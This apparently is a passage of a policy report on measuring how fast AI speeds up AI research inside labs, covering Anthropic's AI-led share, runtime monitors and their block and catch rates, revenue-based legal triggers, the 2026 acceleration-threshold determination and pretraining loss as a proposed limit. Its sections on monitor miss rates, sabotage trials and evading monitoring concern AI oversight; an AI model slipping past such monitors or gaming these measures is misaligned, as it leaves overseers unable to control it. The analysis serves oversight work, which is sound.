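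The gap between 41.3% and 76% does not measure how much selection inflates a lab's success rate, because the figures come from different models and freelance projects are unlike AI research. The index also sets a different standard, since a researcher may be satisfied with a rough result that no client would pay for. The index is still useful for checking the trend. Nobody can raise its score by delegating easier work, so if a lab's production success rate rose sharply while the same models made no progress on the index, the lab should look for a change in its task mix or its judge.

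In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped its index of general capability. An AI lab could run the same kind of test with tasks drawn at random from its researchers' plans, including tasks the researchers would not have chosen to delegate.

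### How Anthropic rates the AI-led share

The AI-led share covers research as a whole, while a success rate covers only the work that people delegate. Anthropic published its first figures for the AI-led share in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes Anthropic's method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned each kind an automation level.

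The levels come from Epoch AI and resemble those for self-driving cars. They run from AL0, where no AI is involved, through assistance, collaboration and AI leadership, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, and none was fully autonomous. Subtracting the AI-led share leaves about 64% at the collaboration level. Some of that work may be close to AI-led, so a modest improvement in the models could move a lot of it to that level at once. If the lab published the share at every level each month, outsiders could anticipate such a jump.

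The 26% figure also depends on how the categories are weighted. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. But if those 98 took up only a tenth of researchers' time, Claude would lead only a tenth of the work when weighted by time. Weighting by current time would undercount the tasks that AI takes over, because they soon take up little human time. Weights based on how researchers spent their time before AI would avoid this.

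OpenAI's data suggest that much the same work remains with people. OpenAI used another Epoch AI scheme to sort the tokens that its researchers' agents produced into six kinds of AI research work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total. Token counts are a poor measure of who directs the research, however, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while a program may take thousands of tokens to write.

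Counting decisions would come closer to measuring AI's share of research. In its study of customers' sessions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A lab could apply the same method to its own researchers' sessions to see whether AI was starting to choose the direction of research or only carrying out more of it.

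Anthropic's AI-led share measures how much of its research the lab lets AI lead, so a change in company policy could raise or lower it even if the models stayed the same. The share therefore doesn't directly show whether the models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. People might still supervise everything at a share of 100%, and models may already be able to lead work that researchers keep for themselves out of habit or caution.

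*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this rise, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The forecast depends on the shape of the curve. If the share of AI-led work kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would reach about 51% in February 2027. If the odds of a piece of work being AI-led kept multiplying by the same factor instead, the share would reach about 92% by that date. Two data points are too few to tell which curve is right, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

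### Oversight and compute

Anthropic reports the AI-led share alongside data on oversight because greater autonomy is more dangerous if nobody is watching. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen and can block or change them. IT之家 reports that in August the system covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month.

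A low block rate can mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Suppose the monitor blocked 21,000 actions, all of them dangerous. It missed about 2,300 more if it catches 90% of dangerous actions, and 189,000 more if it catches 10%. The lab can estimate the catch rate by having a model attempt forbidden actions on purpose, as in the sabotage trials that Chan and colleagues propose. Without that estimate, a usage trigger based on the block rate would be hard to interpret, whether or not it fired.

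Another system reviews agents' work after they finish it. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers, about one in every 2,000 flagged. If agents do more of the research and the number of human reviews stays the same, people will check a smaller share of it. A lab could use the rate of human review as a trigger too, for example by requiring more reviewers before the AI-led share of research may rise.

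Anthropic measured how it divided its compute between AI development and safety research during one week in July. It considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But as Anthropic acknowledges, safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a small share of compute does not prove little effort on safety.

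On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Total compute hardly changed, so a regulator who saw only the total would have missed both the restriction and the shift of work to other models. These figures cover only one week, which is a short sample.

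## Revenue, users and adoption as triggers

Outsiders learn a lab's success rates and AI-led share only when the lab publishes them. Economic uptake is easier to see because companies report revenue to investors. Lawmakers have already written measures of uptake into rules for AI. But revenue and user numbers can rise without any change in a model's capabilities, and a model can become dangerous before it has any customers.

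### What buyers' money shows

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. The two companies' combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. It then more than tripled in eight months, reaching $105 billion by August 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

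Some of this growth probably reflects a real gain in ability. You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. Customers found uses for the new ability and paid for them, without anyone having to design a test. The figures are also hard to fake, because a developer that wanted to stay below a revenue threshold would have to hide sales from its investors, auditors and tax authorities.

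But revenue also grows through diffusion, as more people start using abilities that models already have. If models stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for some time. A revenue trigger could therefore go off long after models last improved.

A sale also shows only that the work was worth buying. Suppose a task costs $100 to do by hand, an AI attempt costs $5 and checking the result costs $10. If half of all attempts succeed, each success takes two attempts on average and costs $30. The customer saves $70 per task, even though a model that fails half the time is far from good enough to replace a researcher.

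### What the Economic Index measures

Businesses do seem to buy on terms like these. The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how customers use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its consumer app, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The data came from one week in November 2025. Claude itself rated 67% of the Claude.ai conversations as successful, but only 49% of the API records. About three-quarters of the API use was automated, meaning Claude did the task with little or no back-and-forth.

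On the API, Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, reaching 50% at tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the trend would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic thinks the gap may exist because people in a conversation can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. Both figures also depend on which tasks users choose, as do success rates inside a lab.

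The index separately rates autonomy, from 1 to 5, by how much Claude decides for itself. Translating a paragraph may need no human help, but it leaves Claude little to decide. In the latest edition, from June 2026, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Claude Code sessions use the strongest models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions on Sonnet models. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork and a single prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic could therefore raise the average by moving customers from chat or Cowork to Claude Code.

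In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the automated share of API use had dropped sharply since November, even though customers had gained access to a more capable model, Opus 4.5, in the meantime. The average value of a task on Claude.ai, based on the hourly wage of people who do such work, fell from $49.30 to $47.90. More people were asking simple questions about things like sports results, and coding was moving to the API. If either measure had been used as a trigger, it would have moved away from its threshold.

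### Why adoption moves without ability

If a developer halves its prices and customers buy twice as many tokens, revenue stays the same even though use has doubled. Marketing can raise sales of a model that has not changed, and regulation can block them. For example, Anthropic offers no service in the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine because of sanctions. Use also varies with income, although the models are the same. Across countries, 1% higher GDP per head is associated with about 0.7% more Claude use per head.

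Habits also affect what customers get from a model. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and 4 points more often after Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people with poor results may have left. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Two companies with access to the same model may therefore buy very different amounts of usage.

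Totals also don't show the uses that capability thresholds are meant to catch. Among work conversations in the June data, those that built an app typically used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while those that gave an explanation typically used about a fifth as many. A trigger based on tokens would give the app at least 15 times as much weight as the explanation, even though the explanation could be far more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.

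The Economic Index would probably not reveal that person either. To protect privacy, the January edition reported a cluster of similar requests only if it contained at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts. In a sample of a million, 499 conversations about the same weapon would not have appeared as a cluster.

### A model with no customers

In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and it brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

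Model 2 had no outside users or sales, so any uptake metric used as a trigger would have been zero. Model 2 is a mild example because its improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, but its uptake would still have been zero if the improvement had been ten times as large. Only internal measures, such as the AI-led share or staff use of the model, could have shown the difference.

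A model can even have low uptake because it is dangerous. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because of its possible cyber capabilities. A lab that holds back a model for safety reasons earns less from it, so among the most worrying models, greater risk may mean lower uptake.

### What the law counts

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which Prighter reproduces, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account seven criteria in Annex XIII.

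Two of these criteria concern uptake: the number of registered end-users, and whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The law presumes such an impact once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the Union. Reaching that figure doesn't classify the model automatically, because the Commission still has to decide. The wording refers to availability rather than use, so on one reading a model could reach the threshold on the day a large cloud platform added it to its catalogue, before anyone had tried it.

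The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, changing other annexes but not Annex XIII. It also made the Commission responsible for supervising AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines, partly because of their reach.

User counts work well as triggers for some dangers. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) discuss models that slant political answers or repeat false claims. The effect on each user may be tiny, but across millions of users it can shift what a society believes, even if the model isn't highly capable. Röttger and colleagues judge that such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

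Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who use a model instead of the businesses that could use it. Each company serving enough users would report how many had sent a given model more than N requests in a set period, such as a month. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. One API account may belong to an app with two million users, so the app's owner would have to report as well. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys because people often don't know which version of a model they are using. They also reject public signs of popularity, such as downloads and search volume, because these are too loosely related to how much a model is used. They don't set a value for N, but they expect the threshold to be in the millions of users.

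The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027. California's SB 53 uses the same two figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

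These laws use compute as a rough proxy for a model's capability, and revenue mostly to identify companies that can afford to comply. Revenue from the whole corporate group counts, so a large retailer that trained one frontier model would meet the revenue test even if it never sold access to the model. A start-up with a more dangerous model and $400 million in sales would not face the heavier duties, though New York requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents.

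Accounting methods can also determine which companies meet the test. When customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its cut of the sale while Anthropic books the full price, according to You and Bye. If customers spend $1 billion this way and the developer's cut is 40%, its revenue is $400 million under the first method, which is below New York's threshold, and $1 billion under the second, which is above it. The Act's definitions include no method for calculating gross revenue.

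A revenue test has an advantage over a count of a model's users because it applies to the company, so it can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. Once a developer passes New York's revenue threshold, its safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. That would include an unreleased model like Model 2 if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

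A federal bill from July 2026 would rely more on spending. It would define a large frontier developer as one with at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months and more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). For a very large developer, the thresholds would be $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Labs pay for training before they have anything to sell, so spending should rise earlier than revenue. But because both tiers also require revenue, a lab that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would fall outside them.

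### Duties that uptake can justify

Uptake is a reasonable trigger for duties that become more important as more people depend on a model.

| Duty | Measure to use | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for bias, false information and common misuse | Monthly users of each model | Small effects add up across users |
| Faster or more detailed incident reporting | Users of each model, or the developer's revenue | A fault can reach more people, and larger companies can staff the work |
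| Resilience, such as backup systems and notice before withdrawing a model | Business customers, with extra weight for critical services | Many organisations could fail at once |

For resilience, the kind of customer matters more than the number of customers. A backup may be more necessary for a model that runs scheduling in 200 hospitals than for one that writes advertisements for 10,000 shops. Röttger and colleagues left use in critical sectors out of their definition of reach, so a regulator would have to count it separately.

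The duties that a trigger imposes also have to match the reason for the trigger. Röttger and colleagues examined a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice and found that its four priority risks all came from frontier capabilities. They thought most of the duties were general enough to cover bias, but some, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would do little to address bias. A regulator that classified a model because of its reach would need to explicitly ask for tests of bias and misinformation.

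A model's uptake should not decide when a lab must secure it against theft, test it for weapons or cyber abilities, or restrict its use in AI research. A dangerous model needs those safeguards before it has customers, and may need them even if it never has any. For the same reason, a developer should not be able to cite low sales as evidence that a model is safe.

A sudden change in one kind of use can still justify reassessing a model's abilities. If biotechnology firms moved much of their design work to a model within a few months, its developer would have good reason to repeat its biology tests and ask the firms' scientists how useful the model had been. The developer should then decide which safeguards to add based on the test results and the scientists' answers, rather than on sales figures.

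## Deciding that the pace of progress has doubled: Anthropic in 2026

A lab that wants to know whether AI is speeding up its research has to measure the research. Anthropic did this repeatedly in 2026 to check whether it had met its acceleration threshold, which requires the rate of capability progress to double, with automation as a substantial cause. In April and August it judged that it had not met the threshold, but on November 10 it told investors that it had.

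### How the capability index works

To measure a rate of progress, a lab needs to score models released years apart on the same scale. A single benchmark won't do, because old models fail nearly all of any test hard enough to distinguish between new ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic adapted the method in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, calling its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The calculation used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

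The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best explain all the known scores. No model has to take every test. In a common form of the theory,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose D = 150 and a = 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and one at 160 scores 73%. At 180 the score is 95%, and at 190 it is 98%. The same ten-point improvement adds 23 percentage points near the benchmark's difficulty but only three far above it.

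Saturation affects the index too. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had a wide margin of error.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new high score and plotted them by date. It then fitted one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint ÷ points gained per year before it

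and a ratio of 2 means that the index is rising twice as fast as before.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and the ratio of later to earlier growth ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong essay, reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a two-point error in Mythos Preview's score could change the later slope by about 12 points a year, or three-quarters of the baseline rate.

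Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared. The upward bend remained, but its size varied widely with the data and method.

### April: faster progress, credited to people

In the April card, Anthropic uses the index as a way to rule out that the threshold has been crossed. If overall progress had not sped up, the company could be reasonably sure that AI had not caused a speedup. But progress had sped up, so Anthropic had to explain why, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

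Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and found that they had made those advances without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive research. It shared some of those details with outside reviewers.

Timing was another reason, because a new model's index score reflects the work that went into building it, and any AI help with that work came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's contribution would show up only in its successors' scores. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it also means that a low reading in April could not show how much the new model was about to speed up progress.

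The company also argued that the fourfold productivity gain in its staff poll would less than double the pace of progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Finally, it had followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection effect, since it had investigated claims of success but not cases where staff might have overlooked the model's help.

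Anthropic based all this on the expectation that AI would double the pace of progress only if models could replace many senior researchers or had extreme specialised skills that staff would easily notice. In its May review of the February risk report, METR had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

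### August: just under two

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in later system cards. It found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and not close to replacing the company's researchers. For Claude Fable 5.1, it described the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends", a phrase that does not specify how fast the trend had become.

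The August risk report covered models up to July 15. Zinner recounts that it used leading indicators to put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup. But while it had given AI almost no credit in April, it now called its AI models "a key factor" in keeping progress at the faster rate.

METR read an unredacted version, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative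 than "less than two".

Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate. But nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and "less than a factor of 2" could also describe 1.2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

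### November: from "imminently" to "met"

METR published its broader assessment of acceleration at Anthropic on the same day as the review. Its staff had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for well-specified tasks were nearer 1.3 or 3.

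The interval includes 2, so the index could not establish a doubling or rule one out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other labs lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

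The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration was about 1.7 in an earlier system card and rose to about 1.9 when recent internal models were added. He thinks someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Zinner compared the versions of Anthropic's prospectus with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released between the last two versions.

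| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed in the past to identify an acceleration until afterwards |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
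| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last amendment also dropped a sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card and the second amendment can both be right. The card covers one model, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing its researchers, while the amendment covers the company's pace of research, including progress it had not yet made. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects. Benchmarks can measure a model only once it exists, so a lab that waited for them would decide after the faster research had taken place.

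Acting on a forecast also makes the decision harder to check. The filing gives no figure or date for the expected acceleration and does not identify the future models Anthropic had in mind. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. The published record does not explain why the assessment changed from "imminently" to "met" in eight days.

### Why attribution to AI is the hard part

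The index measures how fast models improve, whatever the reason. A lab can also progress faster because it bought more chips, hired more people or found a better way to train. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Around then, labs turned to reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and put more effort into reinforcement learning. AI was doing little of the research at the time, so people can nearly double the pace with a new training method, and the curve would look much the same if AI had done it.

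METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of its reasons are redacted.

If both of METR's estimates are right, the pace rose by 0.9 to 1.9 times the baseline, and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline, which is less than the doubling attributable to AI that Anthropic was looking for in April. The July version of the policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of a doubling. An 80% share would easily meet that condition, but it would still be unclear whether the total pace had reached 2 times the baseline or was slightly lower.

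The result also depends on the baseline. One of the policy's baselines is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained without significant help from AI. If that pace was 15.5 points a year, double is 31. If researchers had sustained 20 points a year in 2025 without such help, double would be 40. Progress at 29.5 points a year would then be 1.9 times the baseline of 15.5 but only about 1.5 times the baseline of 20.

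Another way to test the attribution is to calculate how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress, then check whether they work that much faster. Ajeya Cotra did this calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the day after METR's assessment appeared. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

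Her argument has three steps:

1. If algorithms improve faster but training compute does not, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much of it AI caused.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the speedup in algorithms is the square root of the uplift in labour, so the uplift has to be between 4 and 9.
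3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need still more uplift just to maintain it, perhaps 10 times.

The first two steps resemble Greenblatt's formulas, which require an uplift of about 5.3, but the third is a substantial addition. It implies that a lab with a fixed amount of AI help can sustain a doubled pace only if it expands its staff or compute faster than before.

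Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Cotra considers values well above or below 10 plausible, and developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. If Anthropic's unpublished April calculation was right that doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 40 times, even a true uplift of 12 would not have doubled it, and something other than AI must explain much of the acceleration.

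Market measures also have an attribution problem. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covered. This apparent acceleration may reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold.

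In a simple example, one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing 10-fold once it accounts for most of the industry's revenue. If it can, the industry will have moved to a faster trend.

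### What the determination changed

The determination put into effect plans that Anthropic describes as goals, but did not oblige the company to stop developing or releasing models. Besides the security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, Zinner lists systematic alignment assessments, which would combine trying to provoke bad behaviour with studying the models' inner workings. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Its risk reports are to describe progress on these plans, subject to external review.

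The policy also sets out stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and it promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only those pages would not have known that the company had crossed one of its main safety thresholds.

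Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic had acted too slowly or had only disclosed too little. Four days before the second amendment, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa focused on the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed that the factor was below 2 but not that it considered a higher figure plausible. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the acceleration and thought that people who were surprised had misjudged the earlier evidence. He supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers could see the full evidence.

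Anthropic says the redactions protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since publishing the methods behind a speedup could help competitors speed up too. But the argument is less persuasive for a forecast of a future index score, from which a competitor would learn that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it.

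Several critics also gave the company credit. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for letting METR investigate at all, and Zinner accepted that much of the evidence is lagging and that a lab may need to act on expectations. Lorica thought the central finding was significant despite its limitations, and noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

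Twelve days after the second amendment, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text one token at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.904, for instance, is a perplexity of about 2.47, as if the model were choosing among roughly two and a half equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

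Pachocki proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Loss has advantages for this purpose. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has kept falling while many benchmarks became obsolete. A lab can also track loss during training, so it could stop before the model is finished. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than a limit on compute, because recent gains seem to come largely from using compute more efficiently.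 A lab with better methods could stay under a compute limit while its models improved rapidly.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

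OpenAI's models were not necessarily improving seven times as fast, because the slow baseline leaves out much of their earlier progress. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but its loss was almost the same because most of the improvement came after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it but noted that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on.

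A change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can also distort the comparison. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 1,170 over 1,300 tokens, or 0.9 per token. If a new tokeniser splits the same document into 1,170 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, its loss per token rises to 1.0.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most fundamental is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to reason, write code and behave as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his comparisons between loss and AECI scores, in which the loss figures for the OpenAI models are approximate.

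| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. At the baseline rate of 15.5 points a year, that gap is about 1.4 years of progress. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

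The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how labs would respond to a limit. A lab could avoid the limit with little sacrifice by changing its training or the format of the test so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Labs that obeyed the limit would have a reason to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

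A common limit would also require the labs to measure loss on the same text in the same way. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not the values themselves. A limit of 0.8 would therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's curve, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, also gave outsiders a little of the evidence missing from its November filing. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic has not said whether its determination relied on this model, but a jump like that is what an expected doubling would look like.

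Kaplan wants labs to track loss alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Combining measures fixes some of the gaps. A rule that applied once a model's loss fell below 0.89 or its AECI score passed 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. But a lab learns the final AECI score only after it has trained the model, so the AECI threshold could delay the model's use but not stop the lab from creating it.

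## Setting the trigger early enough

Usage data describe the past, and safeguards take time to build. If a lab starts building safeguards only when a measure reaches the level that requires them, it will finish too late. It has to set the trigger lower, by as much as the measure will rise before the safeguards are ready.

### Where the time goes

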